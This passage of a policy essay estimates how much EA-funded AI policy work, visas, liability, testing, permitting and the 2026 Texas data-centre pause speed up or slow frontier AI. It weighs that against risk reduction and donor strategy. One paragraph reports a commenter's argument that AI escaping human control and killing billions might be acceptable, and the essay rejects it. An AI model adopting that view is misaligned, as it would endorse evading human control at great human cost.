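A public computing centre gives universities access to chips they could not afford. A $1 billion centre would cost about as much as the four companies spend in half a day. It would speed up frontier AI by at most 7.5 hours, and only if all its computing power went to frontier training, whereas academics would use it for many smaller projects. When chips are scarce, it could slow the companies slightly by taking chips they would have bought. Mahmood wants the government to expand its own secure computing quickly, mainly so that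 agencies can run AI on classified material, which has little to do with training the next model.

Government purchases of AI services give companies revenue but seldom pay for research directly. Moretti and his co-authors found no relationship between non-research defence procurement and changes in private research. But they also cite earlier work by Mirko Draca in which American firms that won more defence contracts later did more research and filed more patents, so the evidence is mixed. Based on the contract figures above, purchases of existing AI probably bring the frontier forward by less than two days.

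### Visas, liability and testing

Immigration rules could matter more than their cost suggests, since companies cannot quickly train more researchers by spending more. Suppose an easier visa gave frontier companies 10% more research staff, and this made algorithmic progress 5% faster. If compute grows fivefold each year and better algorithms triple what a given amount of compute can do, frontier AI would gain about a week for every year the change lasted, far more than a typical research grant could achieve. But 10% more research staff at every frontier company is a lot to expect from one visa rule, especially as many of these people could have worked for the same companies from abroad. For a moderate reform, a gain of a day or two a year seems a more sensible guess.

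Liability rules make companies pay for harm their systems cause. They could slow AI by lowering the profit investors expect. If a new rule led the four companies to cut spending by 1%, about $7 billion a year, the formula gives a delay of about 2 days. A rule would have to be very costly to cause a much longer delay, unless the possible damages were so large or uncertain that companies refused to train certain models.

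Mandatory testing can directly delay the release of frontier models. A law that held every frontier model for 30 days before release would delay public access by up to 30 days, however much the developer had spent. Developers would need about 14% more compute to gain 30 days, which would cost roughly $100 billion a year at the four companies' rate of spending. A testing office could administer the law for a tiny fraction of that amount.

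Delaying a release might not delay research, however. A company can use an unreleased model internally and start on its successor while testers examine it. If acceleration is measured by when a capability first exists, a test before release hardly changes the date, and a test before training matters more. The voluntary 30 days of early access in President Trump's June 2026 order need not delay even the release, because testers can work while the company prepares to launch.

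### Permits and power

The best answer to the claim that private spending makes policy irrelevant is that the more companies spend, the more they are likely to run into limits that money can't quickly remove, such as a shortage of electricity. If a company can power only 90% of its chips, a government grant for more chips adds nothing, though it might cost billions of dollars. A permit for another power line might cost almost nothing and could raise the company's working compute by 11%, which is a gain of 24 days in the formula.

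Microsoft's $5 billion cut is a small example of such a limit, since the company had the money but not the capacity. Electricity is so cheap compared with the chips it powers that companies will pay far above the usual price for it, and they often build their own generators when they can't get it from the grid.

Mahmood, writing for the America First Policy Institute, thinks a small office that tracked the growth of AI training could have foreseen the demand for energy years earlier, letting the government start removing regulations sooner. The office's budget would have been trivial, but its work might have relaxed a limit on the whole industry. On this account, policy capacity speeds up AI by helping officials anticipate what developers will need, which should worry critics of EA-funded policy work.

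He does not estimate how much sooner the power would have arrived. For a good forecast to have made a difference, officials would have had to change the rules that were causing the delay and get power companies to build for demand that had not yet appeared. AI companies could make the same forecast and had more to gain from publicising it. But they may not have had a receptive official to talk to, and a forecast from a neutral government office might have persuaded people who would have dismissed the companies' lobbying.

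The federal AI Action Plan of July 2025 is a large attempt to relax these limits. Mahmood credits the administration with starting to clear energy bottlenecks through executive orders, changes at the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and a new National Energy Dominance Council. If these measures eventually let developers use 10% more compute than they otherwise could, they would bring the frontier forward by about three weeks. If they removed an obstacle that would have slowed construction every year, the gain would keep growing.

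The plan's effect so far is hard to judge. The four companies' spending nearly tripled in two years, but that growth began before the plan, and so did work on many of the sites that have opened since. Federal officials can shorten federal reviews and offer federal land, but the plan's reach is limited because states and counties control many of the other permissions a data centre needs.

### The Texas pause

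On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, ordered regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the state's main grid until they had completed an audit (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers*, 2026). Abbott had previously welcomed the industry. But large users had asked for 474 gigawatts of power, about 90% of it for data centres, and the most the grid had ever supplied at once was 91 gigawatts, that July (Casper, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*, 2026).

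The grid operator, ERCOT, responded to the governor's letter the same day by postponing its first group study of large projects. It also stopped approving the switch-on of data centres and cryptocurrency mines that use 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. Most developers joining the study had already had to put up security of $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July, or $50 million for a one-gigawatt site, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026).

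On 21 September Abbott also paused environmental permits. The state environmental agency resumed issuing them on 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the pause on grid connections had ended. ERCOT planned to report on its audit by 10 December.

If Texas had been due to supply a tenth of the compute for the next frontier models (an invented figure), and none of it had arrived on time, the formula would give a delay of 24 days. The real effect is probably smaller. The order covered only the ERCOT grid, so it may not have applied to about 50 Texas counties outside it, or to sites that relied entirely on their own generators, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A frontier developer short of power can also switch some of its existing chips from serving customers to training.

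Construction continued at some of the most important sites. In Abilene, Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings on a campus for the Stargate project by September, and the research group Epoch AI estimated that the last two came online around 1 November. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, found that the projects going ahead had both a customer and their own power. One is a plant that Chevron is building for Microsoft without a grid connection.

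Much of the queue was speculative. In September ERCOT conditionally put 204 projects with 66.4 gigawatts of demand in its top tier and excluded 373 projects with 302.2 gigawatts from the study. Thomas Gleeson, the chairman of the state's utility commission, had said in June that much of the requested load would never come to Texas. Pausing projects that would never have been built has no effect on AI, but the top tier's 66.4 gigawatts is still nearly three-quarters of the grid's record demand, so a long pause could delay a lot of computing power.

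Building has also become harder in other places. New York began a year-long halt on similar projects in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections*. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, voted to pause new applications, according to a headline carried by DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. Companies can easily avoid a pause while they can build somewhere else, but this gets harder as more places adopt one.

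These decisions show how much policy can do, but they are weak evidence about EA-funded advisers. Abbott's letter was about the grid, water and the effects on nearby communities rather than the dangers of advanced AI, and a governor, regulators and a county board made the decisions. A Horizon fellow on a Senate committee has little connection to any of them. Someone who wanted to speed AI up or slow it down this way would probably do better to work on state utility rules than on another federal research programme.

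Abbott lost his bid for re-election as governor of Texas on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who takes office in January. FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause* reports that she promised an immediate moratorium on data centres until lawmakers could write stricter rules. If her moratorium covers sites with their own generators, companies will no longer be able to avoid a pause by paying more for power, and will have to wait or build outside Texas.

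## Whether some acceleration would be worth accepting

A donor can want to fund policy expertise even if she believes it speeds up frontier AI a little, because it may also help a government prevent a disaster. Her decision should depend on how much risk each month of acceleration adds and how much risk better policy removes.

### The break-even comparison

Let *r* be the amount by which a good policy would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe, and *q* the chance that a grant makes the difference between getting that policy and not getting it. Let *m* be the number of months by which the grant brings frontier AI forward, and *k* the risk that each lost month adds. On this ground alone, the grant is worthwhile if

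*q × r > m × k*.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 20%, and five more years of preparation would lower it to 14%. That is 6 percentage points over 60 months, so each lost month adds 0.1 points. A fellowship programme that sped up frontier AI by half a month would add 0.05 points. If there were a 2% chance that a law lowering the risk by 5 points passed only because of the programme's fellows, the programme would remove 0.1 points on average, twice as much as it added.

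All these numbers are invented. The table changes one at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Input | Low guess | High guess | Net risk removed at the low guess | Net risk removed at the high guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grant makes the difference (*q*) | 0.1% | 10% | −0.045 points | +0.45 points |
| Risk removed by the policy (*r*) | 1 point | 10 points | −0.03 points | +0.15 points |
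| Time lost (*m*) | 1 day | 2 months | +0.10 points | −0.10 points |
| Risk added per lost month (*k*) | 0.01 points | 0.5 points | +0.10 points | −0.15 points |

The result is most sensitive to the chance that the grant changes the outcome, because defensible guesses about that chance differ by a factor of 100. This input also has the least evidence behind it, since nobody has measured how often fellows change a policy.

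But *q* and *m* tend to rise and fall together. A fellow whose committee ignores her can neither get a safety law passed nor speed up data centres. If both inputs are a twentieth of their original values, the programme has a 0.1% chance of making the difference and brings frontier AI forward by 18 hours. It still removes twice as much risk as it adds. General doubts about fellows' influence therefore shrink the programme's benefits and harms together, and don't make it harmful overall. To conclude that it does harm, a donor needs a reason to think that fellows mostly push in the wrong direction, or that losing time is very dangerous.

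An extra month may also reduce risk more when the most dangerous system is close than it does now. Suppose a grant speeds up frontier AI by one month today, which adds 0.1 percentage points of risk, but also creates a 5% chance that the government can hold back the most dangerous system for six months. If testing lowers the risk by 1 point in each of those months, the grant removes an expected 0.3 points, more than it adds. Muehlhauser wants a power cutoff in data centres for similar reasons.

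Some people think lost months do no harm at all, because they want AI to arrive sooner. One of their arguments is that the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach, so every delay shrinks what a future civilisation could use. Dickens worked out how much. If the reachable region stays usable for a billion years and its volume grows with the cube of time, a delay of 100 years leaves

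*(1 − 100/10⁹)³ ≈ 99.99997%*

of it. On those assumptions, even a tiny reduction in the chance of extinction is worth a century.

Matthew Barnett made a better argument in the comments. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems that escaped human control would be conscious and build a civilisation as valuable as ours. Such an AI might kill billions of people, but during a wait of several decades, billions whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would also die of old age. A utilitarian who does not care whether the future belongs to humans or machines would then have no strong reason to wait. Dickens called this argument better than any he had considered, though he thought such an AI was quite unlikely to create anything so good. Barnett's conclusion depends on indifference between humans and machines, which anyone who funds AI safety to keep humanity alive has already rejected.

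### What a 55% chance of harm leaves open

Dickens's 55% confidence that the world would be better off without Horizon does not settle whether to fund it. With a harm of 1 unit and a benefit of 2, the expected value is

*0.45 × 2 − 0.55 × 1 = +0.35*.

With the sizes reversed, it is −0.65.

Dickens makes a similar argument about donations in general. He compares preventing extinction to voting, where a vote's value comes entirely from the chance that it breaks a tie. Most fellows will never be involved in a close decision about AI, so a fellowship's value depends on the few who are.

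Suppose a fellow tips a decision towards faster permits, and developers get 10% more compute. That brings the frontier forward by about three weeks, which adds 0.07 points of risk if each month adds 0.1. A fellow who tips the vote on a law that cuts risk by 5 points does about 70 times as much good as the first fellow does harm. So if speeding up AI is the only way fellows can do harm, a 55% chance of harm is no reason to refuse the grant.

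Fellows could do far more harm by talking an office out of supporting that law. Losing it would subtract 5 points, as many as winning it would add. With equal stakes, the 55% does decide whether the expected value is positive or negative, and it comes out slightly negative, at −0.10 for each unit. The critics' complaint that respectable advisers crowd out people who talk about extinction therefore weakens the case for a grant more than the complaint that those advisers help to build data centres.

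### Scott Alexander's reply to Dickens

In December 2024 the blogger Scott Alexander replied to Dickens on the EA Forum with a defence of working from within. Dickens had described insiders who waited for more influence and never used it. Alexander said he should match these with cases in which people gained power inside a system and did good with it, which he thought accounted for a significant share of all the good things that have ever happened. Abraham Lincoln could help end slavery because he had won power in a federal government that enforced it. Jimmy Carter courted racist voters to become governor of Georgia and then turned against segregation. (Alexander says Carter ended segregation there, which overstates it, since Congress had outlawed most of it in 1964.)

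Both examples come from government, but Lincoln and Carter had won elections and could give orders. A fellow can only advise someone who has that power, unless she later gets it herself.

Alexander then imagined that nobody who cared about alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend) had founded an AI company. In his scenario, Google, Meta and the Chinese company Baidu were in the lead, one to five years behind where the leading companies actually were and with little interest in alignment. He could not say whether it was worth losing those years to get companies with alignment teams and at least mildly worried chief executives, but he did not understand why so many people were sure that it wasn't. He doubted that anyone would have used the extra time well. Campaigners would have had to lobby for a pause in something that was not yet happening, and they could not have discussed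 alignment in public, since he thought that would inspire people like Sam Altman to found the same companies again.

At 0.1 points a month, speeding up AI by one to five years would add 1.2 to 6 points of risk, so the alignment teams would have to remove at least that much. This is far more acceleration than the hours or weeks that policy grants seem likely to cause. But the founders also gained much more from it, because they controlled their companies' budgets and could hire whomever they liked. The example concerns companies rather than governments, and a donor has little reason to expect a similar benefit from an adviser in a Senate office.

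Dickens replied the next day that Alexander was right about insiders and that his own view had shifted "toward greater uncertainty". He did not concede that the benefits had justified the lost years. Another commenter asked why so many people concerned with safety had left OpenAI if staying was so useful. Alexander had described himself as undecided about whether working from within was better.

### Spending the same money on advocacy

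A grant can pass the break-even test and still be a poor choice if the same money would remove more risk elsewhere. The traditional alternative is technical research, and Dickens built a rough model in which a donation to policy was about three times as cost-effective as one to research. His median guess was that solving alignment would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend only $1 billion, so a donation to research could matter only if one of those guesses was badly wrong. With more pessimistic inputs, policy was over a thousand times as cost-effective. Research was more cost-effective if the chance of solving alignment without government help was close to even. Dickens called the numbers made up and had chosen policy before building the model, so the model mainly shows how sensitive the comparison is to its inputs.

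The former director of the Center for AI Policy wants donors to move money from policy research to advocacy. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers on AI governance in the United States, but fewer than 60 full-time advocates. He argues that governance research does good mostly by making advocates more effective, so it is worth little when there are few advocates. Similarly, a builder with a thousand workers should employ a surveyor, but a builder with one carpenter and five surveyors would finish more houses that year by retraining a surveyor as a carpenter, even if the training took six months. He also thinks that much of the research is several steps away from any law, because it weighs broad types of policy instead of commenting on a particular bill.

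He anticipated the reply that researchers brief officials too. If all 200 or so researchers spent a tenth of their time on advocacy and did it half as well as professionals, they would add the equivalent of ten professional advocates. The ratio of researchers to advocates would still be almost three to one.

The argument is persuasive about which direction the field should move, but less so about how far. One well-drafted bill can serve advocates in every state, so the right number of researchers doesn't depend only on the number of advocates. The former director also had a stake in the answer, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund his center and he expected its staff to need new jobs. He left out government employees and organisations that mainly recruit or train people, so his count is a better argument against funding another think tank than against funding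 Horizon. Advocates also need someone in the office who can follow what they are saying, which makes a good fellow more useful to them.

*Stop Donating to AI Safety Research*, a post on the EA Forum, reports that the AI industry spent more than $100 million lobbying the federal government in 2025, while the largest safety group that can lobby freely spent $310,000. Two mid-level Horizon fellows cost about that much for a year. The post gives Senator Banks's GAIN AI Act as an example of the imbalance's effect. The Senate passed it as part of a larger defence bill in October 2025, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped it after Nvidia lobbied against it. If Banks's Horizon fellow did help with the bill, expertise may have helped it pass the Senate but was not enough to keep it in the final bill against an opponent with more lobbyists.

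American tax law partly explains the gap. Donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity, but the charity can do only limited lobbying. A 501(c)(4) organisation can lobby without limit, but gifts to it are not deductible. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* calculates that giving $1 million to a charity costs a donor with an income of $5 million only $658,750 after federal tax. For the same cost, she could give $658,750 to a lobbying group. The group would have to do about 1.5 times as much good with each dollar to match the charity.

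One reader replied that charities such as PauseAI and Palisade also do advocacy and are short of money, so donors should care more about what a group does than about its tax status. The reader added that lobbying is hard to see from outside, so it is difficult to tell who does it well. The post had claimed that only three of the 158 grants it found from Coefficient Giving's AI fund in 2025 were for policy, but another reader named five more, each over $1 million. The post's author accepted the correction but was mainly looking for grants to groups that could lobby freely, and thought all five recipients were charities.

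An individual donor also has to find a group that will take her money. ControlAI, which briefs lawmakers on extinction risk, was accepting only gifts of $100,000 or more. *AI Policy 501(c)(4) Recommendations for Individual Donors* lists several groups that wanted donations, including the Secure AI Project, the Center for AI Safety's Action Fund and PauseAI US. One reader agreed with the general advice but still found it hard to tell which groups most needed money or did the best work.

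### When advocates do harm

Advocacy is less likely than general expertise to speed up AI directly, but it can provoke opponents who then speed it up. Alexander was more worried about losing goodwill inside the companies. He imagined OpenAI's executives meeting to decide whether to put 10% or 20% of their AI systems to work on alignment research while AI is improving very quickly. If campaigners have taught those executives to associate alignment with people they despise, five more bills like California's SB 1047 might not make up for the damage. He preferred activism that achieves a lot for the goodwill it loses, and was most hopeful about preparing a campaign for a pause later, when the danger would be more obvious.

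Dickens thought this depended on several strong assumptions, including that alignment is basically easy and that the people running AI companies are open to persuasion. Alexander answered that the companies already have alignment teams, so somebody must be deciding how much to give them. Dickens wrote that he didn't expect his own plan, protests for a pause, to work either, and that he was just trying to pick the least bad option.

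Dickens still planned to give $30,000 of that year's $40,000 to PauseAI US. Samin advised against it, saying PauseAI could not avoid actions that might badly backfire. In February 2024 PauseAI US had protested against OpenAI "working with the Pentagon". Samin objected that the company was only helping DARPA with open-source security tools and discussing suicide prevention among veterans, and said some protesters felt misled when they found out. Dickens agreed that misleading slogans were bad but thought this one was a minor mistake, not a deliberate deception. Greg Colbourn added that when the danger is close and large, rejecting every imperfect campaigner could be fatal.

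A donor who moves money from fellowships to advocacy therefore trades one risk of acceleration for another. The risk from a careless campaign is harder to estimate because it depends on how opponents react.

### The unilateralist's curse

If many people can each take an action without the others' consent, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens. This is called the unilateralist's curse, and it can lead a group of careful, well-meaning people to do something most of them think is a mistake.

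Suppose a grant would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each funder's estimate of its value contains a random error with a standard deviation of 2. A single funder will wrongly think the grant is beneficial about 31% of the time. If five funders judge it independently and any one of them can pay for it, the chance that at least one says yes is

*1 − (1 − 0.31)⁵ ≈ 84%*.

Large policy grants don't fit this model well. *Stop Donating to AI Safety Research* describes a field in which a few institutions control the vast majority of the money, and hardly anyone except Open Philanthropy could have given CSET the $105 million that Dickens counted. Smaller funders may also follow the largest one, so there may be fewer independent opinions than donors. With one dominant funder, the chance of making this bad grant is closer to 31% than to 84%.

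But a dominant funder creates a different problem, because the same misjudgement can affect every grant it makes. If Open Philanthropy overrated respectable advisers, as Dickens believes, it would have overrated them at Horizon, CSET and RAND, with no funder of similar size to balance it. Its refusals also matter more than they would in a field with five equal funders, where people running a good project that one funder misjudged could apply to the other four.

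The curse applies better to advocacy, since a protest or an essay needs little money and nobody's permission. Leopold Aschenbrenner could publish *Situational Awareness* without the agreement of other people who worried about AI. Alexander listed the curse among his doubts about activism for this reason. He could imagine moderate and radical groups usefully playing good cop and bad cop, but feared that the least careful group would damage everyone's reputation. Spreading money across many small campaigns would reduce the field's dependence on one funder's judgement but increase this risk.

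Funders can reduce both problems by collecting independent opinions before they decide. If five people estimated the value of the same harmful grant and the funder paid only when at least three were in favour, the grant would go ahead about 17% of the time. The rule would also make the funder less likely to reject a good grant.

### Safeguards a funder could adopt

A funder could select fellows partly for their judgement about risk. Horizon already sets a paid work test, which could ask for a memo on a policy that would both improve security and bring more compute online, such as faster permits for data centres that meet strict security standards. A good applicant would notice both effects and say what evidence would change her mind. An applicant who saw only the jobs or only the danger would be a worse adviser to any office. The funder need not test whether applicants believe AI could cause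 extinction, which would confirm the suspicions of Horizon's critics and probably exclude some of the best applicants.

Published records of fellows' work would help fill the largest gap in the evidence. Offices have good reasons to keep their memos private, but with their consent, a programme could publish a short summary of each fellow's subjects and any public results a year or two later. Someone outside the programme could then classify the work as likely to speed AI up, slow it down or do neither. If a third of 100 randomly chosen pieces looked harmful, the 95% confidence interval for the true share would be about 24% to 43%, compared with 4% to 78% for the six works Dickens reviewed.

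Some groups would object that their best work has to stay secret. A commenter named Jason answered a similar objection to Dickens's review by saying that groups can choose secrecy, but small donors then can't take the secret work into account. He thought large funders, who can ask to see more, could adjust their giving to make up for what these groups failed to raise from others.

Limits on placements are harder to design. A funder could refuse to pay for posts whose main purpose is to build or buy more powerful AI, and favour testing bodies, export-control offices and committees that write safety rules. But a defence agency that gets no fellows will still buy AI, perhaps with less caution. A funder that chose its fellows' offices could also be accused of planting staff in Congress. Horizon lets fellows approach hosts themselves, which is a good defence against that accusation. A published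 cap on the share of fellows in any one kind of office would interfere less with fellows' choices than a list of banned employers.

Review by sceptics would probably be the easiest safeguard to start with. A funder could pay several critics, including someone who wants a halt and someone who has worked in the US government, to spend weeks on a programme instead of an hour or two. Under a confidentiality agreement, the critics could read private memos and talk to hosts. The programme could correct factual mistakes before the critics published their conclusions. They should write down their estimates before comparing them, to keep them independent. Even at $50,000, the review would cost less than 2% of what Open Philanthropy spent on Horizon's 2022 cohort.
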